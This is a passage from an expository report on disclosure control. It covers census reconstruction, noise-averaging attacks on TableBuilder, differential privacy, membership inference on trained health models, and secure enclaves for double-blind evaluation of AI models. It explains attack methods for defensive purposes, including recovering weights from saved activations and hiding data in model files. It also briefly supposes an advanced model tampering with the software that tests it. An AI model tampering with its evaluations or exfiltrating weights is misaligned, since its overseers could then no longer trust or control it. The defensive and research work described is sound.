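where the sum runs over all sexes, ages and ethnicities. Commercial software finds whole numbers that satisfy all of a block's equations at once. For one block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, there is only one solution. It contains a single man aged 67 to 69, who is White and not Hispanic, so anyone who knows of a man that age living there learns how the census recorded his race.

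A solution would be much less informative if many others fitted the tables equally well. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that the number of possible reconstructions was practically infinite. Abowd and colleagues calculated how much any two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the solutions could not differ at all. An attacker could establish this from the public tables alone, and would then know that her records were identical to the swapped ones the Bureau had used. Muralidhar's objection holds for the exact ages of people over 21, because the block tables group those ages into ranges of two or more years.

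The experiment also shows how disclosure accumulates. In an earlier version without two of the tables on race, the reconstruction was unique for 83 million people, and adding those tables raised the number by 14 million. Across the country, 92% of the reconstructed records matched people's original census responses when the team used age groups, and 47% matched when they used exact ages.

The reconstructed records have no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to a list of named people. Each match linked a name to a race and ethnicity. The team then used the confidential responses to check how often the results were right.

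| Attacker's list of names | People matched | Race and ethnicity correct | Share of matches correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data from around 2010 | 166 million | 68 million | 41% |
| Accurate details taken from the census itself | 268 million | 209 million | 78% |

Only 37% of the commercial records agreed with the census on the person's block, sex and age group. A government or large company might have had a much better list, though probably not one as accurate as the census.

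### How much of the match was luck

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, argued that these totals proved very little because the Bureau had not compared them with guesswork. They were responding to earlier results, in which 46% of the reconstructed records matched somebody in the same block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. To find out how many matches to expect by luck, they filled 10,000 imaginary blocks with random people and then drew random combinations of age and sex. In 52.6% of cases, somebody in the block had that combination. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right 77.8% of the time, so the expected match rate is

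0.526 × 0.778 ≈ 0.41

This is only slightly below the Bureau's 46%. Ruggles and Van Riper also noted that the match rate was higher in large blocks, although reconstruction ought to be easiest in small ones. A large block is more likely to contain any given combination of traits. In another of the Bureau's tests, swapping half of all households reduced the match rate only from 44.6% to 42.7%, which would be strange if most matches came from real people's records.

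Francis (2022) points out in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* that, for the named matches, assuming each person belongs to the majority race of their block works about as well as the attack. The census is supposed to let people learn which race is the majority.

Abowd and colleagues concede that guessing does as well overall. With the commercial list, a guesser who always chose the majority was right about 76 million people, compared with 68 million for the reconstruction. They reply that the total is the wrong measure, because confidentiality fails only when an attacker learns something about a person that the attacker could not have learned if that person's record had been left out of the tables. In a county where 97% of residents are White, anyone can guess that a particular woman there is White, whether or not she filled in a census form. The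 people to examine are therefore those who differ from their neighbours. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, the guesser is right about the nine but always wrong about the tenth, whose privacy is most at stake.

The team therefore looked at people who differed from their block's majority, lived in a block with a unique solution, and were its only resident of their sex and age group. For those they could match to the commercial list, the reconstruction gave the correct race and ethnicity 95% of the time. Guessing the majority was right 3% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's make-up was right 21%. This result covered 587,000 people with the commercial list and 2.4 million with the accurate list.

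Chance cannot explain a gap that large, so the Bureau is right that its tables disclosed confidential answers. But the people clearly exposed made up roughly 1% of the population, so Ruggles and Van Riper are also right that the national totals greatly exaggerated the problem. In a later rejoinder, Ruggles predicts that an investigator would give up after finding that most of the reconstructed data are wrong. That seems less likely now, because the investigator could work out which blocks have only one solution and ignore the rest.

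The two sides also disagree about how much the reconstruction matters. Ruggles and Van Riper consider the census answers not very sensitive and doubt that an outsider would go to so much trouble to get them. This is a fair argument about race, which is often visible or on record elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues answer that they used race only as an illustration, and that people would mind more if an attacker learned that their child was adopted or that more people lived in their home than the lease allowed. Abowd and colleagues did not try to reconstruct those facts.

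### Averaging away the noise in TableBuilder

An attacker can do more with a system that answers questions on request than with the census tables, which were fixed in advance. One such system is TableBuilder, a website where the Australian Bureau of Statistics lets people design their own tables of census data. The software adds a small random number to each count and shows very small counts as zero. It adds the same number whenever the same people make up a count, so a user cannot average the noise away by repeating a question.

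Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, got round this by asking different questions whose true answers add up to the same total. To illustrate the idea, suppose that an attacker wants the exact number of nurses in a city. She asks for the number of nurses in some age groups, then for the number in all the other age groups, and adds the two answers. She repeats this with a different division of the ages, and so on. The software adds fresh noise each time because the groups contain different people, but the true sum is always the number of nurses. If the noise is equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to 2, each sum is typically wrong by about 2, and the average of 200 sums is typically wrong by about

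2 / √200 ≈ 0.14

Rounding to the nearest whole number then almost always gives the exact count. This also defeats the rule that hides small counts. If only one man in his thirties lives in a suburb, TableBuilder shows a zero. The attacker can instead recover the exact count for a larger group that includes men of that age in that suburb, recover the count for the same group without them, and subtract.

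For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar ran the same algorithm on synthetic records instead of the real census data, with noise of up to 2. Using 400 questions for each value, or about 43,000 in all, they recovered every count in a column with more than 107 different values. TableBuilder had no programming interface at the time, but a script could have sent the questions through its website. Keeping the size of the noise secret would not have helped much, because with 200 questions they could discover a range of ±5 more than 95% of the time. They conclude that the soundest remedy is to increase the noise as users ask more questions.

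### What the simpler defences cost

Minimum counts protect a small number only if nobody can calculate it from the rest of the table. If a table shows 20 households, of which 12 rent and 5 own their homes, a reader can work out that a blank for the remainder stands for 3. The office then has to blank a second figure, a step called complementary suppression. The 1980 census rules did not include this step, but they still removed up to 84% of the cells when Abowd and colleagues applied them to the 2010 tables used for drawing voting districts. That loss would have made the tables useless for their main purpose, and the rules still would not provably have stopped reconstruction.

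Rounding preserves more of the table, but its errors are small and do not grow with the number of releases. Rounding to the nearest five changes a count by at most 2. Dinur and Nissim's attack on a database of 10,000 people can tolerate errors many times larger if the attacker has enough answers. Rounding therefore protects the few tables in a research article reasonably well, but it would protect billions of census statistics only weakly. Grouping values into ranges has a similar limit, since most of the block tables in the census experiment already grouped ages.

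Noise of a fixed size has the weakness that Asghar and Kaafar exploited, and it also makes research harder. *Statistical modelling under differential privacy constraints* (2023) describes how an analyst of small areas in Australia can build TableBuilder's noise into the statistical model, although the published documents do not give enough detail to reproduce that noise exactly. Swapping records is another form of noise, but the Census Bureau found that it would need an enormous amount of swapping to protect people. After it swapped 5% of households in a test, the reconstruction was still correct for 98% of the most exposed people. After it swapped 50%, the figure was 76%, and most of the statistics were much less accurate than under the method the Bureau eventually chose.

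Limiting overlapping queries seems the most direct defence against differencing. A server could refuse any question about a group that differs from an earlier group by fewer than ten people, but it would have to store every question from every user. Comparing pairs of groups would not have protected Carol's income, and the server could not account for tables published by other organisations. A refusal can also reveal information. If the server will not let a researcher exclude left-handed nurses, she learns that the hospital has only a few of them. An early question of little value could also cause the server to refuse an important one from a later researcher.

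### Spending a privacy budget

Differential privacy, the method planned for the US tax server, deals with accumulation by charging for every answer. Formally, let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. A procedure M satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible results R,

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R]

When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. If three answers have privacy losses of at most ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, their combined loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃. This is true however the attacker chooses the questions or combines the answers, so the data holder does not have to predict which combinations are dangerous.

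Consider a town in which 500 people have diabetes, and a total budget of 1. One person can change a count by at most 1, so under the formula for the planned tax server the typical noise is 1/ε. A data holder could divide the budget in several ways:

| Number of counts released | ε spent on each | Typical noise in each count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 |

A researcher who asks for one count might see 501. If she asks for a hundred counts, she might see 400 or 600 for the same group. The attack on TableBuilder no longer works, because asking for the same total a hundred times and averaging the answers leaves an error of about 100/√100, or 10, which is larger than the error from using the whole budget on one question.

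The budget also limits what she can learn about one person. If she starts out thinking that a neighbour is as likely as not to have diabetes, the neighbour's record can raise that probability to at most

e / (1 + e) ≈ 73%

by the time the budget is gone. With a total budget of 0.1, the limit would be 52.5%.

This guarantee holds only if all users draw on the same budget. If 20 researchers have a budget of 1 each and pool their answers, the total is 20, and e²⁰ is about 485 million, which is no protection. If they share a budget of 1, each gets a twentieth of it and has to accept 20 times as much noise. Once they have used it up, the data holder has to stop answering or accept a weaker guarantee. This would be a serious problem for an archive such as LIS, whose users submitted about 36,000 programs a year in the early 2000s. If each program released a single count and got an equal share of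 one year's budget, every count would have noise of about 36,000. More refined accounting can reduce this considerably, but the noise still grows with the number of programs.

Differential privacy was more practical for the 2020 census because the Census Bureau could plan its main tables in advance and divide the privacy budget among them. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the 2010 data, the reconstruction's accuracy for the most exposed people fell from 95% to 22%, about the same as proportional guessing. The overall share of reconstructed records that matched real responses fell from 92% to 37%, and in blocks with fewer than ten people it fell from 74% to 8%. The Bureau judged the results accurate enough for drawing voting districts. Ruggles and Van Riper expected the added error to make census data significantly less useful for social, economic and health research.

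The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the June order that threatens the Bureau's synthetic data, has also ended the Bureau's use of this method for new products. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that the ban on noise covers swapping and synthetic data, and acknowledges that coarsening or withholding figures instead can reduce detail for small areas and groups. The order's stated aim is accuracy. But the reconstruction succeeded because the Bureau had published a huge number of fairly accurate counts, so without noise it will have to publish far fewer of them or accept much more disclosure.

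The Bureau plans to release trial tables in mid-2027 to help it decide what to do for the 2030 census. Outside researchers who publish results from its research data centres may still use other methods, including noise, if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own.

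## Trained models as outputs of health research environments

Researchers increasingly want to take trained models out of health research environments, for example so that hospitals can use them to predict which patients are at risk of cancer. Staff must then check that the weights don't reveal the patient records used in training. An AI laboratory would be protecting the weights themselves, but its staff would face the same practical problem of deciding whether a large file of numbers contains something that should stay inside.

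### Why a checker cannot read a model

Someone checking a table can see which group of people each number describes. A regression is harder to interpret, but even a very large one has perhaps a hundred coefficients. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, point out that a machine learning model can have millions of parameters, usually stored in a binary file that people cannot read.

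Output checkers treat regression coefficients as safe statistics. Ritchie and colleagues think model weights do not belong in the same category, even though each weight also depends on many records. A statistician wants to find a general relationship, such as whether tall people are better at basketball, but a machine learning model has to predict how good a particular person will be. The model therefore often has enough parameters to fit unusual individuals closely.

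Some model files also contain the records used to train the model. A nearest-neighbour model predicts a new patient's outcome by looking up the most similar past patients, so its file has to include every training record. A support vector machine, another common method, keeps some of the records. Researchers often don't know this, and checkers can't always tell the records from the other numbers in the file.

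Research environments were poorly prepared for such requests. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 14 environments in the UK and 6 elsewhere. The study found no mature processes or tools for checking models, only manual checks that were probably inadequate.

### A leaf with one patient

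A decision tree is one of the few models that a person can read. It sorts patients by a series of questions into groups called leaves, and predicts the same outcome for everyone in a leaf. Suppose that a hospital trains one to predict depression after a heart attack:

```
Under 30?
  no:  2,000 patients, 22% developed depression
  yes: Female?
    no:  12 patients, 25% developed depression
    yes: 1 patient, 100% developed depression
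```

Anyone who knows a woman under 30 who had a heart attack at this hospital can learn from the tree that she developed depression. A table with the same cell would fail any minimum-count rule. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) notes that a checker could look for such leaves in a single tree with some work.

This becomes impractical with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees. One tree might put the young woman in a leaf with 14 other patients, and another might put her in a leaf with 40 different ones. Both leaves are large enough, but she is the only person in both. Her outcome also shifts the prediction of every leaf that contains her, so the forest can reveal her even though no single leaf does. As with differencing, a checker would have to examine combinations of leaves, across what can be hundreds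 of trees.

### How attackers find out who was in the training data

A model usually makes more confident predictions for its training records than for new ones. The gap is larger if the model is overfitted, meaning it fits peculiarities of those records that do not occur elsewhere. Membership inference uses this gap to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

DARE UK gives the example of a published model that predicts whether a cancer drug will work. Everyone in the training data had cancer, so an attacker who can show that a certain politician was among them has learned his diagnosis. She could proceed as follows:

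1. She invents similar patients and uses some of them to train an imitation of the model, following the published method.
2. She compares the imitation's confidence for the patients she used with its confidence for those she left out.
3. She trains a second model to tell the two groups apart by confidence alone.
4. She enters the politician's publicly known details into the real model and gives the resulting confidence to her second model.

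In a related attack, attribute inference, the attacker works out a missing fact about someone. In another of DARE UK's examples, the attacker knows that a politician is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma, but does not know his weight or blood pressure. The hospital records four categories of weight and five of blood pressure, so she tries all 20 combinations. The model's confidence is 93.8% for the correct combination and at most 57.7% for any other. The training data were only 200 invented patients, which made the attack unusually easy. Still, it took just 20 queries, so limiting the number of queries would be a poor defence.

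Large models can also memorise whole passages of their training data. Jefferson and colleagues cite an attack that recovered training examples from GPT-2, an early language model, and showed that memorisation can happen even without overfitting.

These attacks all come from outsiders, but Ritchie and colleagues also worry about a researcher who hides records in a model before asking to release it. They consider hiding records in a table hardly worth the trouble, but a model file has much more room. A weight often takes up four bytes, and replacing the last byte changes its value by at most about 0.003%, which would rarely affect predictions noticeably. A model with a million weights could therefore carry a megabyte of hidden data, or 20,000 patient records of 50 characters each. Staff could destroy this data by rounding the weights, but they would also have to guard against data hidden in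 other places.

### What GRAIMATTER recommended

DARE UK's recommendations came out of GRAIMATTER, a project on how research environments should check models. Its team ran 1,066,950 experiments on open health datasets, training several common types of model with different settings and attacking them. They scored membership attacks partly by the chance that an attack ranks a random patient from the training data above a random patient who wasn't in it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means the attack separates the two groups perfectly.

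For many settings of a random forest, the score was 0.5 on one dataset and 1.0 on another. An environment therefore cannot approve a model just because a similar one was safe on different data. GRAIMATTER advised staff to attack each model before releasing it, using some records withheld from the researcher. It also advised them to discuss the risks with researchers at the application stage and to charge for the extra work.

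The alternative is to keep the model on the environment's server and let outsiders send it queries. This prevents them from inspecting the weights, and the server can restrict their queries. Training with differential privacy is another option, but GRAIMATTER found that the necessary noise typically makes a model too inaccurate.

The team found no reported case of anyone stealing personal data from a trained model. That is only mildly reassuring, because health researchers had released few models by 2022 and a successful attacker would have no reason to announce the theft.

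### Testing a model with SACRO-ML

SACRO-ML, a free set of Python tools, automates much of this advice. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes checks before and after training. Before training, the software compares the researcher's settings with limits the environment has set. For example, the usual Python software lets a leaf contain a single patient, while GRAIMATTER's sample limits require at least five. If the researcher overrides a warning, the checkers will see that she did.

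After training, SACRO-ML attacks the model in three ways.

**The likelihood-ratio attack** examines one record at a time. The software trains many comparison models, some with a patient's record and some without it. Suppose the models trained with the record give the patient's true outcome a probability of about 95%, and the others give it about 60%. If the researcher's model gives 94%, its training data probably included the patient's record.

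The worst-case attack uses information that no outsider would have, namely the real model's predictions for patients whom staff know to be in or out of the training data. Staff train a classifier on some of these predictions to tell the two groups apart, then test it on the rest. They cannot know what attacks people will invent after a release, so they use this one to estimate how bad a leak could be.

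**The attribute attack** removes one fact from each record and tries to recover it from the model's confidence. Its result is a ratio:

risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly / share of other records guessed correctly

If the attack recovers the blood pressure of 30% of training patients and 20% of other patients, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 or less means the model reflects only general patterns, such as the link between weight and blood pressure. A higher ratio suggests the model is leaking facts about the people in the training data.

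SACRO-ML also checks for tampering. In a demonstration that DARE UK reproduces, a researcher trained a decision forest with leaves containing as few as two patients, then changed the recorded minimum leaf size to ten. The software compared the file with a copy it had saved at the end of training and recommended against releasing the model.

### Predicting risk before training

The likelihood-ratio attack takes a lot of computation because it can require a hundred comparison models. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, therefore looked for ways to reject risky models earlier. They found that the absolute risk of a group of settings depends on the data, but its risk relative to other groups ranks fairly consistently across datasets.

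They used one dataset to derive simple rules for spotting the riskiest fifth of settings, then tested the rules on five more. One rule flags trees that can be more than seven levels deep with leaves of seven patients or fewer, unless other settings limit how finely the tree divides its patients. A tree could therefore meet GRAIMATTER's sample minimum of five and still be in the riskiest group. The rules were right 91% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the type of model. Because calling every model low-risk would have been right 80% of the time, a better measure is the share of the riskiest settings that the rules flagged, which was between 78% and 98% on each new dataset. Avoiding those settings usually reduced accuracy very little.

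Preen and Smith also adapted three rules for ordinary statistics to trained models. They checked for small groups, near-certain predictions about a class of people, and too few records per parameter. Models that failed these checks were almost always vulnerable to the likelihood-ratio attack, but many that passed were vulnerable too. Failing a check can therefore justify refusing to release a model, but passing all three does not show that the model is safe.

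Even the full attack produced ambiguous results. Of about 73,600 combinations of data, model and settings, only 451 gave results clearly better than chance when the attack was allowed to misidentify no more than 1% of outsiders as people in the training data. Several datasets had fewer than 2,000 patients, so 1% of the outsiders was only a handful of people and chance was hard to rule out. When Preen and Smith instead compared the records rated most and least likely to be in the training data, the results were nearly always better than chance.

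The tests covered only tree-based models. A neural network often has more weights than training records, so the check on records per parameter would reject most large networks, whether or not they are dangerous.

### What environments allow now

Policies still differ widely. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), which gives access to data from long-running population studies, has one of the strictest. Since May 2026, researchers may not bring in trained or partly trained models, weights or related training materials, or take any model out. They can use AI methods inside the environment if these are scientifically appropriate, ethically approved and safe. In December 2025, UK LLC still allowed researchers to ask to bring models in. It expects to relax the import ban as it understands the risks better.

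UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* requires researchers to judge whether a model could reproduce participants' records or generate equivalent ones. If it could, sharing the model counts as sharing the data, which UK Biobank forbids. The principle is sensible, but many researchers are not equipped to make that judgement.

The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC) considers requests case by case. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* allows researchers to bring in models after staff check for malicious files and for permission to use any sensitive data used to build them. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* treats even a move between two projects in the same environment as a release followed by an import. According to *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss,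 Squires and Thompson, 2025), Dementias Platform UK assesses a model's risks before considering release. It can also host models securely so that others can test them without seeing the data.

*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a common framework with 28 recommendations that cover a project from design to release. The framework sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do, which would let staff reserve their most demanding tests for the models that need them.

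### Probes, activation files and adapters

A laboratory that lets researchers study a checkpoint would receive many requests to release files of this kind, including probes, adapters and saved activations. A probe is a small model that predicts something from another model's activations, such as whether a statement in the input is true. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Saved activations often take up very large files. A reviewer cannot check any of these by eye, and a dishonest researcher could hide pieces of the checkpoint in them, just as she could hide patient records in a model trained on health data.

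Activation files can give away weights even if the researcher is honest. A typical step in a language model multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to produce a new list y:

y = Wx

If a file contains both x and y for enough different inputs, anyone who has it can solve for W, much as the Census Bureau's team solved for people's records. If x and y are each lists of 10,000 numbers, about 10,000 varied inputs would be enough to recover all 100 million weights in W, apart from small rounding errors.

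SACRO-ML's attacks would not detect this, because they test for training records, not stolen weights. It would be more useful to have researchers show that a model came from running a particular piece of code, which is one of the controls Ritchie and colleagues suggest. A laboratory could go further by running the code itself and releasing only its own copy of the result, so nobody could edit the file by hand. Staff would still have to check the code for instructions that copy weights into the output.

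Ritchie and colleagues expect model releases to be rare enough for a detailed review of each one. That is reasonable for hospital models, but a researcher might train hundreds of probes in a week. A laboratory could instead adopt UK LLC's rule and let none of these files leave. The rule would hinder its researchers less than it hinders health researchers, because a hospital model has to leave the environment to help patients, whereas a probe or an adapter is of little use without the model it was made for. A researcher could run her probe inside the environment and take out only its accuracy.

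## Evaluations of proprietary models inside secure enclaves

Remote execution services such as LISSY protect only the data holder's secrets. LIS can read every program a researcher submits and every result it sends back. Few economists would object to this, but organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities don't want developers to see their questions, because a developer could train the next model on them. Secure enclaves offer a way around this problem by isolating a computation in hardware so that the machine's operator cannot read it. They can also prove to outsiders which code is running. (The SL5 draft standard uses "weight enclaves" differently, to mean isolated segments of a network.) Since 2024, evaluators and AI companies have been trying to use secure enclaves to test a model while each side keeps its secrets from the other.

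### Secrets on both sides

An evaluator who queries a model on the developer's ordinary servers sends her questions in readable form. The developer can promise not to store them, but she can't check, and test questions also end up in training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined. The evaluator could avoid the risk by running the model on her own machines, but the developer would then have to give her the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, since each side needs something the other wants to keep private.

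Developers mostly deal with the problem by limiting what they give evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, evaluators and governments may soon struggle to verify companies' safety claims about losing control of AI.

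### How attestation works

The procedure by which an enclave proves what it is running is called remote attestation. Suppose that an evaluator wants to send her questions to an enclave in a cloud company's data centre. As Trask and colleagues describe it, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
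2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. An employee of the cloud company who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.
3. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the layer before it computes its hash. This is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the software.
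4. The enclave creates a second pair of keys, for receiving data.
5. The evaluator sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes, the new public key and her random number.
6. She checks the signature, her number and the hashes. If everything matches, she opens an encrypted connection tied to the public key in the report and sends her questions.

The random number stops the cloud company from showing her an old report, signed before it changed the software. The public key stops it from passing on a report from a genuine enclave while collecting her questions on a different machine. The hashes typically form a chain, in which each new layer updates a running record:

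new record = hash(old record, hash of next layer)

Changing an early layer therefore changes every later record, and software that loads afterwards cannot restore the original.

A hash on its own shows only that some fixed program is running. To identify the program, somebody has to compile the published source code and get the same hash. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. The evaluator does not have to compile the code herself, because one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution. She does have to trust the lowest layer, the chip manufacturer's firmware, whose source code is secret. Trask and colleagues accept this partly because the firmware is the same for every customer, so the cloud company cannot alter it to attack one of them. They describe the scheme as safe as long as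 the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude.

Language models run mainly on graphics processors, so the protection must cover them too. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two ways to do this. The graphics processor can support the protection directly, as NVIDIA's H100 does, or engineers can connect one without that support to an enclave on an ordinary chip.

### What a correct hash leaves open

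Software with the right hash can still leak data. If the enclave's operating system accepts remote logins, an administrator could log in after the chip has signed its report and change the program. Designers therefore remove logins, keyboards and screens, and restrict what the enclave can send over the network, but mistakes are easy to make. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a WhatsApp feature that uses enclaves to summarise private messages. The auditors found several flaws that undermined the feature's privacy, and Meta fixed them. The auditors concluded that any input the hashes do not cover can become a weakness.

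The hashes also identify the software only as it was when it loaded. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could halt a test if an advanced model tampered with the software testing it, because the hash would no longer match. That would work only if something measured the software again while it was running.

For a laboratory guarding a checkpoint, the more important limit is that an enclave does little to protect against the person whose program runs inside it. If a researcher's approved program copies weights into its results, the enclave will run it correctly and deliver the weights to her. The laboratory would still need to review code and outputs. The enclave would mainly protect the weights from the laboratory's own system administrators, who could otherwise read them from a server's memory.

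### PySyft and the 2024 trial

PySyft is free software for submitting code to run on data that belong to somebody else. The nonprofit OpenMined has been developing it since 2017. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists the US Census Bureau as a past partner. As in OpenSAFELY, researchers write their programs using mock data. In an AI evaluation, both the model and the test questions are confidential, so two data holders must approve the program.

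OpenMined first tried this on a model in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, so neither side controlled the machine.

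A researcher wrote the evaluation using mock versions of the model and the questions, then submitted it with a statement of what it would read and who would receive the results. Staff on both sides reviewed the code and could check the enclave's attestation. Once both sides had approved, the software sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the program, returned the results to the researcher who had started it, and shut down.

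The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, agreeing on what to run. At that pace, approving the fifty different programs a researcher could try in an afternoon in a trusted research environment would take more than 22 hours. Fixed evaluations suit the method much better, because one approved program can put thousands of questions to a model.

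The trial was a rehearsal of the procedure, with no real secrets at stake. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Participants found the technical detail excessive and asked for something as simple as the padlock that browsers display for a secure website.

### The Gemini pilot

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced tests in which both the model and the questions were real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare a model that has already seen its test questions to a student who has peeked at the exam, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Two organisations evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, an American institute that works on auditing AI companies, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. These questions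 came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe in their 2026 report, one side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special privilege. Both sides then request an attestation report. If their programs must fit together closely, they first exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark. Each side uploads its confidential files and its code, then reads and approves the other side's code. The enclave runs nothing until both sides have approved, and it sends the results only to the parties chosen in advance.

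Code can be confidential too, since a developer's program for running a model reveals the model's architecture. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code. A companion tool, syft-restrict, confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as one that adds two tables of numbers, and none of these functions can send anything over a network. In principle, Google could hide the order in which Gemini adds and multiplies, and AVERI could still be confident that the hidden code was not sending AVERI's questions to Google.

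This only partly worked. Gemini's software uses functions that Google wrote itself, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore accepted some code that was neither open to inspection nor restricted to the list. The enclave's operating system was open source, but outsiders could not reproduce the exact builds because these depend on private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

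Those gaps are serious because the enclave ran in Google's cloud. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the company operating the machine, and AVERI wanted to hide its questions from Google. AVERI had to trust Google at several points where attestation should have made trust unnecessary. The arrangement still protected well against accidents, such as an engineer adding stored questions to a training set, which are probably the more common danger. It is weaker evidence that enclaves can protect weights, because Gemini never left Google's data centres. A company that placed its weights on somebody else's machines would rely much more on the enclave.

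Trask and colleagues publish no test scores, so the pilot's main result is that the procedure worked. They again found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The model fitted on a single H100 processor, whereas the largest models need many processors working together. The 2024 trial's report warns that the timing of messages between those processors could reveal something about the model's design.

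People who use Gemini cannot tell from such a test whether they are getting the same model. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which includes a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, proposes that the enclave sign the benchmark results and post them in a public register. Users could then check whether the model answering them is the one that auditors tested.

### Results that the model's owner cannot read

According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the evaluators' questions nor Gemini's responses. AVERI decrypted the responses, and its staff judged them. In health and census research, by contrast, the data holder can usually inspect any output that leaves. Because Google could not do this, it had to protect its weights by reading the evaluator's code before the program ran.

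An approved list of functions is enough protection when the evaluator's program only sends prompts to the model and collects its written answers, since any paying customer can do the same. The risk is greater if the evaluator hides some of her code from the developer. The list keeps hidden code off the network, but code that can read the weights can copy them into a table of results using ordinary arithmetic. LISSY's filters are similarly weak against disclosure through permitted regressions. Trask and colleagues say that the list should also exclude functions that could leak the developer's intellectual property, but they do not explain how to identify them. The safest rule is probably to give hidden code no access to the weights.

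### Recording activations in an enclave

The Gemini evaluators saw only the model's outputs. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested whether an enclave could also support interpretability research. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports the measurements on behalf of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave service. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in showing that the overhead is modest, but its breakdown is detailed enough to be useful.

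Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 processors. To record activations it used vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. The tool attaches hooks, small pieces of Python code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. With the hooks attached, enclave protection added 33% to 38% to the running time. The lower figure belongs to GLM-5.1, and the higher one apparently to a second model, which also supplied these timings:

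| How the model ran | Without enclave protection | With enclave protection | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| One instruction at a time, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| One instruction at a time, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

For GLM-5.1 the enclave added only 6.7% when the model ran normally.

The hooks slow the model down indirectly. The main processor must send the graphics processor hundreds of instructions to produce one token. To save time, the software normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token, a technique called CUDA Graphs. A replay never runs the Python code in the hooks, so the tool has to switch the recording off and send every instruction separately. Under enclave protection, calculations still run at nearly full speed, but all traffic between the two processors has to be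 encrypted, and sending instructions separately creates far more of it. The middle row of the table confirms this explanation, because sending instructions one at a time accounts for most of the slowdown even without hooks.

Switching off the recording also makes the model take about three and a half times as long, even without encryption. With hooks and encryption together, it takes almost five times as long as normal. Researchers who use this tool outside an enclave already accept most of that delay, so the extra delay from the enclave should not deter them. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest that the software could send separate instructions only for the layers under study and replay the rest, but nobody had built this when they wrote.

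### An interface for signals without weights

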